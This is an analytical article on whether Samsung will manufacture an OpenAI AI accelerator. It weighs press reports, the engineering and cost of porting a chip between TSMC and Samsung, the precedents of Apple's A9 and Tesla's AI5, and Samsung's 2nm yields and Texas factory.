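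The same headline called the arrangement "double-sourcing with TSMC". That term means that two foundries make the same chip, but the article acknowledged that OpenAI had not said whether Samsung would make Jalapeño or another processor. If Samsung made a different chip, OpenAI would have two foundries but no second source for either chip.

Shaik (2026), in *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI*, omitted the conditions. Writing for SamMobile, a site devoted to Samsung's products, Shaik stated that Samsung would manufacture a custom chip for OpenAI, "likely for AI inference". Inference is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI's only announced processor is an inference chip. But Kim's quoted words do not support Shaik's certainty that Samsung will make the chip.

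The American news site KSL posted the Reuters story at 2:57 p.m. Seoul time on 9 September, and Shaik's article was online by 5:22 p.m. Reuters did not add OpenAI's clarification until the next day, and outlets that had already copied the earlier version did not necessarily update their articles. TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips*, dated 10 September, reported accurately that Kim had not explained Samsung's role but left out the clarification. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Deepens Samsung Partnership Around Next-Gen AI Chips* was unusual in giving both the clarification and SamMobile's claim.

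None of these outlets cited its own source for the claim about manufacturing. Several articles that seem to agree about Samsung's role therefore rely on the same piece of evidence, Kim's sentence, which they interpret differently.

### Could it be Jalapeño?

Jalapeño is the least likely of OpenAI's processors to be the chip Kim meant. He spoke of chips that OpenAI was developing, but Broadcom had said a week earlier that it was already shipping Jalapeño. A Samsung version would also need its own layout and another round of fabrication and testing.

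The schedule also makes a Samsung version less likely. If one had reached tape-out in the month of the press conference, it would enter service around October 2027 at Jalapeño's pace of about thirteen months from tape-out to first deployment. By then, Broadcom expects to have delivered most of that year's 1.3 gigawatts of the TSMC version, and Gen 2 would be well advanced.

Kim could have been loosely calling Jalapeño a next-generation chip, since he doesn't work on the chip team and Jalapeño was not yet in any data centre. But if he meant Jalapeño, Samsung's reported part in it is the memory.

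### Could it be Gen 2?

The phrase "next-generation chips we are developing" fits Gen 2 well. That chip was reportedly close to tape-out, which would also justify the statement's references to production and progress.

If OpenAI had chosen Samsung as Gen 2's only foundry, engineers would have spent much of 2026 fitting the layout to a Samsung node, and Kim's sentence would be literally true. If TSMC is making Gen 2 and Samsung is to be a second source, work on a separate Samsung layout would have to be under way already, or the Samsung version would arrive long after the first. Either arrangement would involve a large team at Broadcom or another design firm and a financial commitment to Samsung, and news of such projects often leaks. The Korean press reported Samsung's memory deal for Jalapeño in March 2026, three months before OpenAI unveiled the chip, but it has published no comparable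 account of Samsung being chosen to make the Gen 2 processor.

Kim's mention of a "longer-term approach" is even harder to reconcile with a chip that was about to go to the factory. Samsung could still be the foundry for Gen 2, because neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has named one. But in that case, Kim's vaguer remarks that day and OpenAI's statement the next day would both have been meant to hide a contract he had accidentally revealed.

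### Could it be Gen 3?

Gen 3 fits those vaguer remarks much better. In September 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom were still working on concepts for it, so OpenAI could compare foundries without throwing away a finished layout. "In-depth discussions" with Samsung about what its future nodes and packaging could offer would make sense at that stage.

The word "production" doesn't fit, since nobody can have been producing Gen 3. Money Today's version, research *on* production, avoids this problem. Comparing foundries also doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them. The comparison would normally include TSMC, and a customer negotiating with TSMC has good reason to make Samsung's interest known.

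### Could it be memory?

Memory is the only kind of chip for which Samsung and OpenAI have a published agreement, and that agreement is preliminary. If the reports about Jalapeño are right, Samsung is already producing HBM4 for OpenAI's first accelerator and would be an obvious candidate to supply the next two. Kim could fairly have called supplying this memory cooperation on production.

His wording fits less well, because OpenAI does not develop memory. It buys HBM and designs a processor to go beside it. That division is becoming less clear at the base die under each stack. Samsung and other memory makers have been working on base dies for later generations of HBM that let the customer specify some of the die's circuits. Such a die might, for instance, take over part of the memory controller's work and free some of the processor's limited area. OpenAI's architects would then be designing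 part of a chip that Samsung's foundry made and Samsung's memory business built into a stack. "Joint production and research" would describe that arrangement better than an ordinary foundry order, in which the customer designs the chip and the foundry produces it. But no report says that OpenAI has commissioned a custom base die.

This distinction affects whether the press's later inferences hold. If Samsung made only the base die, it would not replace any of TSMC's output, and we could infer nothing from the news about how many processors OpenAI wants beyond what TSMC can supply.

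### Could it be a chip for phones?

On 8 September, the day before Kim spoke, Channel Insider's *Samsung, Arm Team Up on 2nm AI Chip* (2026) described a different project. Samsung and Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones, were reportedly developing a 2nm chip to run AI on smartphones and other devices. Arm would provide the accelerator architecture and core design technology. Samsung's System LSI business would design the complete chip, and Samsung Foundry would make it.

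The on-device chip that Arm and Samsung are reportedly designing is probably not the one Kim meant, although the two stories appeared within a day of each other. Kim was talking about chips "we are developing", but Arm and Samsung divide all the reported design work between them, which leaves OpenAI with nothing to develop. An on-device chip also runs on a few watts from a battery, unlike a data-centre accelerator. OpenAI could well become a customer for such a chip, because it has been working on consumer devices since 2025, when it bought the hardware company founded by the designer Jony Ive. Even then, Samsung would not be sharing the manufacture of OpenAI's data-centre accelerators with TSMC.

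### Could it be research with no order behind it?

Foundries do a lot of work with companies that have not ordered anything. A prospective customer typically signs a confidentiality agreement and receives a process design kit, a set of files containing the node's design rules and models of how its transistors behave. Engineers can use these files to estimate the size, speed and power consumption of their design on that node. They may then put a few test circuits on a wafer shared with other customers, which costs far less than a full set of masks for one chip. Samsung and OpenAI could both call this joint research, and either could stop without breaking a contract.

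This reading needs the fewest assumptions. The 2025 letter of intent already provides for joint development in semiconductors, and OpenAI's clarification referred to that letter. The reading also agrees with Money Today's wording and Shin's "in-depth discussions", and it explains why OpenAI had nothing to announce. It is compatible with the memory supply too, since Kim was probably not separating Samsung's businesses as carefully as an engineer would. Kim most likely meant that Samsung was supplying memory for OpenAI's accelerators and that the two companies were studying what else Samsung might make for a later one, perhaps Gen 3.

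The word "production" in the Reuters quotation weakens this account. If Reuters translated Kim exactly and he chose his words carefully, more than study was going on.

### What has emerged since

Sam Altman flew to South Korea on 30 October 2026. The next day he met about 50 Samsung executives at the group's training centre in Yongin, south of Seoul, and then had lunch with SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom. According to Jie, the discussions at Samsung were about using AI to make the group's businesses more competitive. Altman said he hoped to deepen cooperation with Samsung, but Jie described OpenAI's accelerators as a project with Broadcom and reported no foundry order, though the visit would have been a good time to announce one.

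Jie thought memory supply was the pressing reason for the trip. Samsung's HBM for 2027 was already sold out. SK hynix said its production was effectively committed through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise by 121 per cent in 2027, partly because more of it would be the expensive HBM4. Under these conditions, a company planning several gigawatts of accelerators would need to court Samsung even if it never intended to have Samsung make its processors. The visit is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wants Samsung's memory, but it adds almost nothing to the case for a foundry deal.

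By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Samsung had confirmed or denied that Samsung would fabricate an OpenAI processor. OpenAI Korea's statement of 10 September was still the only official explanation of what Kim had said.

OpenAI has been slow to name its manufacturers, which makes its silence weaker evidence against a deal. Its October 2025 announcement of the Broadcom agreement did not mention TSMC, although Jalapeño was a month from tape-out there. OpenAI named TSMC only when it unveiled the chip in June 2026, seven months after tape-out. If Gen 2 goes to the foundry around the end of 2026 and OpenAI behaves the same way, it may not name the manufacturer until the middle of 2027.

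## What it takes to make a processor at two foundries

A company that wants to use both TSMC and Samsung can have both make the same chip (dual-sourcing), place one generation with TSMC and the next with Samsung, or buy the dies for a single package from both. These options differ greatly in cost. Dual-sourcing is the most expensive, but it is the only one that gives the customer a fallback for a chip already in production.

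### Three ways to split the work

Dual-sourcing protects against trouble at one factory. If an earthquake stops TSMC's lines, or TSMC gives the capacity to a bigger customer, the customer still gets Samsung's version. In return, it pays for a second layout, set of masks and round of testing for a chip that does the same job as the first.

Placing successive generations with different foundries costs much less. A new generation usually moves to a new node anyway, so engineers have to draw a new layout whichever foundry they choose. Switching foundries does mean losing some design tools. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, developed a tool with TSMC that moves analog circuits from one TSMC node to another up to three times as fast as engineers working by hand, according to I-Connect007's *Cadence Custom/Analog Design Migration Flow Accelerates Adoption of TSMC Advanced Process Technologies*.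 The tool covers only TSMC's nodes. In return, the customer learns to work with a second foundry and can bargain harder over the generation after that. But if Samsung made Gen 3 and ran late, the customer would have no fallback, because TSMC would have no Gen 3 layout to fabricate.

Some small AI chip companies also place different chips with different foundries. The Korean firm Mobilint uses Samsung's 14nm node for its 25-watt Aries chip and chose TSMC's 12nm node for its 3-watt Regulus chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's foundry customers reportedly flock to TSMC*. The article calls this a "dual-foundry approach", although neither chip has a second foundry.

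Jalapeño's package probably already combines a processor die made by TSMC with memory base dies made by Samsung. Splitting a package this way lets the customer choose a process for each die based on suitability or spare capacity. For instance, OpenAI could move a future input/output die to Samsung and use the freed TSMC wafers for compute dies. But a package can't be completed until all its dies arrive, so each additional supplier increases the risk of a production stoppage.

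Suppose each foundry independently has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time. A package that needs dies from both would have an 81 per cent chance of being complete on time. A dual-sourced chip would have a 99 per cent chance of arriving on time from at least one foundry, though perhaps in half the planned numbers.

### Redrawing the chip for Samsung

Porting a chip to another foundry leaves the RTL largely the same, but engineers have to choose a Samsung node, and nodes with similar names can use different transistors. TSMC's 3nm node uses FinFETs, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon. Samsung's 3nm and 2nm nodes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds each of several thin, stacked sheets. Designers strengthen a FinFET by adding whole fins, but they can adjust the strength of a gate-all-around transistor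 in smaller steps by changing the width of its sheets. Circuits tuned for one kind of transistor will run at a different speed and leak a different amount of current when engineers rebuild them with the other.

The logic is the easiest part to convert. Synthesis software translates the RTL into standard cells, which are small circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit store. Samsung has its own library of cells, so the software has to repeat the translation. Another program then places the cells and routes the wires between them under Samsung's design rules. Much of this is computing time, but engineers have to plan where the large blocks go and fix the programs' mistakes.

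On-chip memory is harder because it consists of millions of copies of one tiny cell, which each foundry designs for itself and makes as small as its process allows. Cell size matters a great deal for a die like Jalapeño's, which is only about 18 square millimetres short of the reticle limit. If memory took up a third of the die, or 280 square millimetres, and the other foundry's cell were 7 per cent larger, the memory would grow by almost 20 square millimetres and the die would no longer fit. The architects would have to remove some memory or some cores, so the two versions would no longer be the same chip. A denser node would avoid this problem, which is one reason to port to Samsung's 2nm node rather than its 3nm node.

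The circuits that send data on and off the die need the most new work. They are partly analog, so they depend on exact voltages and currents, and a synthesis tool can't regenerate them from RTL. The customer must license a version made for the new node or pay someone to design one. Synopsys, another design-software company, sells many such blocks for Samsung's processes. TechPowerUp's copy of a Synopsys announcement lists logic libraries and embedded memories along with links such as PCI Express, 112-gigabit Ethernet and UCIe, which connects dies within a package. Some of the listed blocks were still in development. A version of Jalapeño would also need an HBM4 interface that works on the chosen node at about 10 gigabits a second per wire.

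Software can speed up this analog work too, but most published successes involve moving designs between processes at the same foundry. TechPowerUp reports that Cadence and Samsung automated the move of some analog blocks from Samsung's 4nm node to its 2nm node. Synopsys describes a similar move from Samsung's 14nm node to its 5nm node. Engineers first mapped every device, parameter and layer in the old design kit to its counterpart in the new one. The software then adjusted the circuit and tested it under hundreds of combinations of conditions. The same mapping is harder between TSMC and Samsung, particularly when one foundry's transistors use fins and the other's use sheets.

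### Timing, power and masks

Once the layout exists, engineers have to make it run at full speed, which is called timing closure. At an illustrative clock speed of 2 gigahertz, each tick lasts 500 picoseconds, and a signal must pass through all the gates between two storage cells in that time. A path that takes 480 picoseconds at TSMC has 20 to spare. If Samsung's cells and wires are 6 per cent slower along that path, it takes 509 and the chip fails. Engineers can use stronger gates, which draw more power, or move the cells closer together. They can also split the path in two with an extra storage cell, but this changes the RTL, so they have to verify the design again. A large chip has many millions of paths, and fixing one can break another.

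Engineers also have to repeat the power analysis for Samsung's process, because the pattern of voltage sag across a chip depends on the foundry's metal layers. If a compute die draws 500 watts at 0.7 volts, roughly 700 amps flow through its finest wires. Voltage sags where many units switch on together, which slows the gates there, so a layout can pass its timing checks and still fail in use. Engineers have to check the final layout against Samsung's rules with software that Samsung has certified for the node.

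Careful customers try out the riskiest circuits on a test chip before they commit the whole design. This is especially worthwhile for the memory interface and the network links, because they contain analog circuits, for which simulations are least reliable. Test wafers can take several months to come back, but other work continues in the meantime.

The foundry then makes a full set of new masks, because every layer differs from TSMC's. A set for a leading-edge node commonly costs tens of millions of dollars, and each later revision of the chip needs new masks for the layers it changes. A Samsung version would have its own faults and need its own revisions, and a fix for the TSMC version would often require a separate layout change in the Samsung one.

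### Packaging, qualification and software

A compute die made by Samsung must also be packaged with its memory. TSMC is unlikely to do this, because its own customers already want more packaging than it can provide. In TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC has no such reason to package Samsung's dies. The Samsung version would more likely go into a Samsung or Intel package, which engineers would have to design and test separately because its base, connection positions and behaviour when heated would be different.

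Qualification also has to be repeated, because test results from TSMC's silicon are little help in predicting how Samsung's will age. An accelerator for cars typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek (2026). Data-centre chips run at milder temperatures and have shorter service lives, but Jalapeño's planned 13 months to first deployment is in the same range.

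If both layouts faithfully implement the same RTL, they should produce exactly the same numerical results, so OpenAI wouldn't need to retrain or convert its models. The differences would be in speed and power. Jalapeño's programs must request data before the cores need it, and how far ahead depends on how fast the cores run compared with the memory. A Samsung version with a lower clock speed could run the same programs, but the schedules that Codex found for the TSMC version might no longer be the fastest. OpenAI could search for new ones, since it has automated much of that work. It would probably also keep the two versions in separate racks, because when chips divide a single model, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest.

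### How long it takes

Wei has argued that customers can't change foundries quickly. On TSMC's January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Wei estimated that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced technology fully, and another one to two years to increase production after approving the product. By July the estimate was about five years in total.

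Wei was answering questions about competitors and had an incentive to make leaving TSMC sound slow. OpenAI planned only about two years from Jalapeño's concept to its first deployment, with a team that had never made a chip together. But it hired Broadcom to help, which already knew TSMC's nodes well. Wei's longer estimate is more plausible for a customer that has nobody with that experience.

### Broadcom's part

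If OpenAI divided the work as it did for Jalapeño, Broadcom would do most of the port. It would adapt the layout to Samsung's design rules, make sure the chip met its timing and power targets, and supply or license the high-speed links. OpenAI would change the RTL where necessary, check that the new version worked correctly, and retune its software. Samsung would provide the design kit and make the masks and wafers.

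It isn't publicly clear how much experience Broadcom has with Samsung's advanced nodes. Broadcom buys the great majority of its outside wafers from TSMC, according to its annual reports, and TSMC makes the chips for its best-known accelerator projects, Google's TPUs and Jalapeño. In September 2024, Reuters reported that Broadcom had tested wafers from Intel's 18A process and concluded that the process wasn't yet ready for high-volume production. Broadcom may well have run similar trials at Samsung, but those wouldn't be enough to give it a library of proven blocks.

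Broadcom took years to develop its network links, and it can reuse a design for other customers only if they use the same node. If it made a Samsung version for OpenAI alone, that work would serve a single customer. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the links on a separate input/output die made at TSMC and moving only the compute die to Samsung. The Samsung die would then need the memory interface and a short link to the TSMC die, but not the long-distance network circuits. OpenAI would still need a TSMC die in every package, and someone would have to package dies from two competing foundries together.

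OpenAI could also hire a different design firm for the Samsung version. But Broadcom presumably owns the blocks it contributed to Jalapeño, so OpenAI would need Broadcom's permission to pass them to a competitor.

### What a second design costs

International Business Strategies, a consultancy the industry often quotes, estimated in 2018 that designing a 5nm chip would cost about $540 million. Its later estimates are about $590 million for 3nm and $725 million for 2nm. These totals include architecture, verification and a lot of software, much of which a port would reuse. They are also for a large and varied chip. Makers of bitcoin-mining chips have reached the same nodes for far less money because they lay out one small circuit and repeat it thousands of times. An AI accelerator repeats its cores similarly, but it has more kinds of block and links that are much harder to design.

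A second version of an existing accelerator would therefore probably cost less than those estimates. If it cost $500 million, including masks, test chips and qualification, that would add $5,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, or $500 in a run of a million. The table shows the same calculation for a cheaper port and for the consultancy's full 2nm estimate.

| Cost of the second design | Added cost per chip, 100,000 chips | Added cost per chip, 300,000 chips | Added cost per chip, 1 million chips |
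|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2,000 | $667 | $200 |
| $500 million | $5,000 | $1,667 | $500 |
| $725 million | $7,250 | $2,417 | $725 |

The cost of the port should be divided by the number of chips that the second foundry makes. If OpenAI ordered a million chips and took 100,000 of them from Samsung, the port would add $500 to the average cost of a chip, but OpenAI would have paid an extra $5,000 for each Samsung chip.

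A lower wafer price is unlikely to cover the added cost of using a second foundry. Suppose TSMC charges $20,000 for a wafer and 45 of its 60 dies are usable, so each usable die costs about $444. If Samsung charged 25% less and had the same yield, OpenAI would save about $111 per die and would need about 4.5 million chips to recover $500 million. If only 34 of the 60 dies on a Samsung wafer were usable, each would cost about $441, and almost all of the saving would disappear. The processor die is also a small part of a finished accelerator's cost, so even a large discount on it would reduce the total only slightly.

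If TSMC can't supply the extra chips at all, the gain per chip is the difference between what an additional accelerator is worth to OpenAI and what it costs to make. Nvidia's accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a gain of $5,000 is plausible, and 100,000 chips would then pay for porting the design. Dual-sourcing a large accelerator makes sense mainly as a way to get more chips or as insurance, and much less as a way to get cheaper ones.

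This calculation leaves out engineers' time, which may matter more than the money. The engineers who could port Jalapeño or Gen 2 would otherwise be finishing the next generation. The second version also has to arrive early enough to be useful. If OpenAI meant to buy a chip for eighteen months and the Samsung version came six months late, a third of that period would have passed, leaving many fewer chips to spread the cost over.

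### Apple's A9

The best-known case of dual-sourcing is the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s, which Apple released in September 2015. Samsung made one version on its 14nm node and TSMC made another on its 16nm node. Chipworks, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, measured the Samsung die at 96 square millimetres and the TSMC die at about 104.5. Apple sold both in phones that looked identical.

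Owners soon found out which version they had and began comparing them. Some reported that phones with TSMC's chip lasted nearly two hours longer in Geekbench's battery test, which keeps the processor busy until the phone dies. Apple replied that such tests weren't representative and that battery life varied by only 2 to 3 per cent in normal use. Independent tests largely supported Apple. Consumer Reports found no meaningful difference. Ars Technica found small differences in most of its tests, but its TSMC phone lasted more than a quarter longer in Geekbench. The testers had only a few phones, and even chips from the same factory vary somewhat.

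Apple could call the Geekbench result unrealistic because a phone's processor is idle most of the time. OpenAI would keep its data-centre accelerators busy most of the time, which is the kind of use where the two A9s differed most. It would also notice smaller differences than phone owners would, because electricity limits how many accelerators it can run. If Samsung's version of a chip drew 10 per cent more power for the same work, a data centre with a fixed power supply would get about 9 per cent less work done.

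The A9 was also a good candidate for dual-sourcing. Apple sold more than 13 million of the new phones in their first three days, so even an expensive second design added only a few dollars to each. Both nodes used FinFETs and had similar densities. The dies were small enough that about 670 fit on a wafer, compared with about 60 for Jalapeño. Apple still had TSMC make all of its next chip, the A10, in 2016.

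### Tesla's AI5

Tesla's AI5, an inference chip for its cars and Optimus robots, is closer to what the press imagined for OpenAI. In November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently", and that Tesla's goal was for its AI software to work identically on both (post reproduced in 3DTested's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*). TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean report that TSMC would use its N3E node and Samsung a 2nm node. Musk said TSMC would make its version in Arizona and Samsung would make the other in Taylor, Texas.

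Tesla is using both foundries because it expects to need AI5 in high volume. Musk thinks the chip will be among the most-produced AI chips ever, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*.

Musk announced AI5's tape-out in April 2026 and thanked both foundries. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that James Kim, an engineer at Samsung Foundry, wrote on LinkedIn in July that the Samsung version had reached tape-out, then deleted the post after Korean media reported it. The two announcements seemed to conflict because Electrek had understood Musk to mean that Tesla had already sent AI5 to both companies. EVwire offers a sensible explanation, which is that Tesla finished its design in April and Samsung finished turning that design into a layout for its node in July.

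Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese design firm, reportedly helped Tesla with the TSMC version, while Samsung and Tesla engineers worked together for several months on Samsung's, according to Kim's post. *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC* (Jin, 2026) reports that the TSMC version was about a quarter ahead. It also notes that TSMC's version uses FinFETs and Samsung's uses gate-all-around transistors, so their costs and performance may differ. Neither version was in volume production by the end of November 2026, so nothing comparable to the A9 battery tests exists yet.

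The short gap of three months shows that a well-prepared customer can run two layouts almost in parallel, but AI5 is much easier to port than Jalapeño. AI5's die is about half the reticle limit, which leaves plenty of room to grow on a less dense node. Its memory is twelve ordinary packaged chips around the processor on a conventional base, so Tesla needs no HBM interface or advanced packaging from either foundry. Samsung had also made Tesla's previous two generations of car processor, so their engineers had years of practice together. OpenAI has no known history of that kind with Samsung's foundry.

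Having two foundries hasn't yet secured Tesla's supply either. *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 Musk told investors to expect high-volume production of the AI5 chip around the middle of 2027. Four months later, *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产* (财联社, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who thought volume production in 2027 unlikely. GUC had received more 3nm capacity from TSMC, but not enough for all its customers, and was serving Google and Microsoft first because their orders were steadier and more profitable. Tesla would get a small allocation, which would go to robots before cars. Neither Tesla nor GUC responded to the report.

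The sources' explanation covers only the TSMC version. The second layout will have been worth its cost if Samsung's Texas factory delivers in 2027 while Tesla is waiting its turn at GUC. If Samsung is also late, Tesla will have paid for two versions without having enough of either.

Tesla seems to have moved away from dual-sourcing for its next chips. In November 2025 Musk said AI6 would use the same two foundries as AI5. Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* later described a plan for Samsung to make AI6 and TSMC to make an improved successor, AI6.5.

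## What Samsung's foundry could deliver

Tesla's AI5 and its successor, AI6, both depend on a Samsung factory in Taylor, Texas, that was still receiving equipment in the autumn of 2026. Samsung already makes 2nm chips in South Korea, but its best-known 2nm products are phone processors. An accelerator the size of Jalapeño has about seven times the area of a typical phone processor, and a foundry that can mass-produce phone processors can't necessarily mass-produce chips that large.

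### The Korean factories

Samsung began mass production on SF2, its first 2nm process, in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. Its Korean foundry sites are at Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Giheung, all south of Seoul. In July 2026 Samsung told investors that it had begun mass production on the second generation of the process, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "파운드리 흑자전환 가까운 시일 내 가능*. A new phone chip on that generation was due in volume in the last quarter of the year.

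The older 4nm node matters more to the foundry's present business. Samsung uses it for the base dies under its HBM4 stacks, and planned to start volume production of a 4nm AI processor for a large unnamed customer before the end of 2026. Samsung also said that the base die had reached the highest yield in the foundry's history, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. That is good news for HBM4 buyers but weak evidence about yields on a 2nm accelerator, because a base die is far smaller than Jalapeño's compute die and Samsung has had years of practice at 4nm.

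Beyond 2nm, Samsung has agreed with some customers to develop test chips on a 1.4nm process. Harrison Kim may have had this kind of work in mind.

### Taylor

Samsung announced the Texas factory in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. Construction stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and press reports at the time attributed the delay to a lack of customers and poor yields from the process Samsung planned to install. The federal government cut its planned subsidy from as much as $6.4 billion to at most $4.745 billion as the project shrank. Tesla signed its contract in July 2025, and Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of the first equipment in April 2026.

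According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung intends to run SF2P+, a third version of its 2nm process, at Taylor. It planned to begin trial production by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2027, with an eventual capacity of around 50,000 wafers entering the line each month. The factory will start with new equipment, new staff and a new version of the process, so its early yields could easily be worse than those in Korea.

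Samsung was roughly on schedule at the start of December. On 29 October it told investors that the clean room was running and that it was moving equipment in. In *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, Wang (2026) expected trial runs in the second half of December and commercial production in 2027. EconoTimes was more optimistic in *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (4 December), putting full-scale production in early 2027.

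Early 2027 is probably too soon. A 2nm wafer spends months in the factory, so wafers started in late December would not come out until spring, and engineers would then need time to work out why some dies were bad. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*, Samsung forecast that a large customer's new 2nm product would enter volume production in the second half of 2027. If that customer is Tesla, which seems likely, Taylor won't be making chips in large numbers before then.

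Reports conflict about the status of a second factory on the site. *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reported that in August Samsung was asking equipment suppliers to complete safety paperwork for it, months before construction was due to start. In late October, *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격* (고, 2026) described construction as getting under way in earnest. Three days later, Samsung said only that it was reviewing ways to expand, including another factory, and gave no location or date. EconoTimes reports targets of 2029 for trial production and 2030 for mass production. On that schedule, the second factory would be far too late for Gen 2 and possibly too late for Gen 3.

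### Fifty-five per cent of what?

In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung's 2nm yield was near 55 per cent, which is too low for the foundry to make a profit on its advanced nodes. Samsung doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't check the number, and its meaning depends heavily on the size of the chip.

The figure most likely refers to the Exynos 2600, the phone processor Samsung introduced as its first 2nm product. Borecraft's blog post *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore* put the yield of SF2 at around 50 per cent when that chip launched. A rise to 55 per cent some months later is plausible. Phone processors are usually a little over 100 square millimetres, and the calculation below assumes 120.

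The formula for random defects, yield = e^(−*AD*), can also be used to calculate defect density from yield. A 55 per cent yield on a die area *A* of 1.2 square centimetres gives a defect density *D* of −ln(0.55) / 1.2, or about 0.5 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 1.4 per cent of dies at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres would be free of defects. At Jalapeño's 840 square millimetres, the share would be 1.5 per cent, or about one die per wafer.

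Jalapeño's die covers as much silicon as seven of these phone processors, so it is flawless only if all seven areas of that size are flawless. If each area has a 55 per cent chance of being flawless, the chance that all seven are is 0.55 to the seventh power, or 1.5 per cent, the same result as the formula gives.

If the 55 per cent came from a larger chip, Samsung's process would be much better than this. The table shows what the figure would imply for Jalapeño if it came from a phone processor, a chip about half the reticle limit such as Tesla's AI5, or a chip as large as Jalapeño. The last column allows for clustered defects.

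| Chip with the 55 per cent yield | Flawless dies of Jalapeño's size, random defects | Flawless dies of Jalapeño's size, clustered defects |
|---|---|---|
| 120 mm² | 1.5% (1 of 60) | 8% (5 of 60) |
| 430 mm² | 31% (19 of 60) | 35% (21 of 60) |
| 840 mm² | 55% (33 of 60) | 55% (33 of 60) |

Clustering helps large dies because several defects often land on the same one. A scratch or a burst of dust might put ten defects on two dies, whereas ten scattered defects could ruin ten. Engineers often describe this with the formula (1 + *AD*/*α*)^(−*α*), where a smaller *α* means stronger clustering. The table uses *α* = 2, a common choice. The figure for a phone-sized chip rises from 1.5 to 8 per cent, which is still far too low for a commercial accelerator.

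### Spare cores

A company would sell an accelerator this large only if it could use dies with some defects. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, released in 2020, used a 628-square-millimetre die that Samsung made on its 8nm process. The die had 84 processing blocks, but the card used only 68, so up to 16 could be faulty.

Jalapeño allows something similar, since Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI can switch off faulty cores and memory channels. They don't say how many it can spare, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the die has 64 cores that fill 80 per cent of its area, and that OpenAI needs 60 of them to work. The remaining 20 per cent, which might hold the control logic and the links to other dies, has no spares. At 0.5 random defects per square centimetre:

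- the chance that the part without spares has no defects is 43 per cent
- the chance that no more than four of the 64 cores are faulty is 77 per cent
- the chance of both, and so of a usable die, is 33 per cent.

Four spare cores would therefore raise the number of usable dies on a wafer from about one to about 20. Each additional spare would help less, because the part of the die that has no spares limits the yield to 43 per cent. The designers of a Samsung version would want to shrink that part or duplicate its circuits, even if this made the chip somewhat slower.

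Spare memory channels could be worth even more than spare cores. A fault in a connection between the die and its HBM may appear only after assembly, when six expensive memory stacks are already in the package. If OpenAI can turn off the faulty channel and still use the chip, it saves the memory as well as the die.

One drawback of spare cores is that OpenAI would probably switch off good ones on the better dies, so that every chip runs the same number and slower chips don't hold up the rest. The calculation leaves out dies that have no defects but run too slowly or leak too much current, which a spare core can't fix if the whole die is affected.

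Dust on the masks is another problem for very large chips. A mask for phone processors carries several copies of the chip, so a particle spoils only one copy in each exposure, but a mask for Jalapeño has room for only one copy, so the same particle damages every die on the wafer. Foundries can protect masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest layers, with a thin transparent film called a pellicle. Borecraft argues that Samsung's reluctance to use pellicles is a handicap at 2nm and below. Taylor may be the first Samsung factory with a qualified process for them, but Samsung hasn't confirmed this.

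A yield of about a third would be expensive but not prohibitive. At an illustrative $20,000 a wafer, 20 usable dies would cost $1,000 each, compared with $444 when 45 are usable. The extra $556 is small next to the price of a finished accelerator. The lower yield would be a greater problem for supply, because each usable chip would take more than twice as much of the factory's capacity. Five thousand wafers a month, a tenth of the goal for Taylor, would provide about 100,000 usable dies at the lower yield and 225,000 at the higher one.

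### Who has booked the wafers

For years Samsung's foundry had too few customers. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the foundry could be running close to capacity in the second half of the year. Samsung had already said in July that its nodes at 8nm and below were as busy as they could be. In October Kang Seok-chae, a vice-president of the foundry business, forecast that demand for those nodes would far exceed capacity in 2027 and utilisation would be above 100 per cent. Factories measure utilisation against a nominal capacity, which they can exceed a little by running equipment harder. Samsung plans to add capacity at 8nm, 4nm and 2nm.

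Samsung benefits from appearing busy, because it has been raising its prices and says the increases are helping the foundry towards a profit. But the claim fits other reports. On 9 September, the day of Kim's press conference, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES published *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* by Wang (2026). EconoTimes wrote in December that Samsung had assigned all the first factory's planned capacity.

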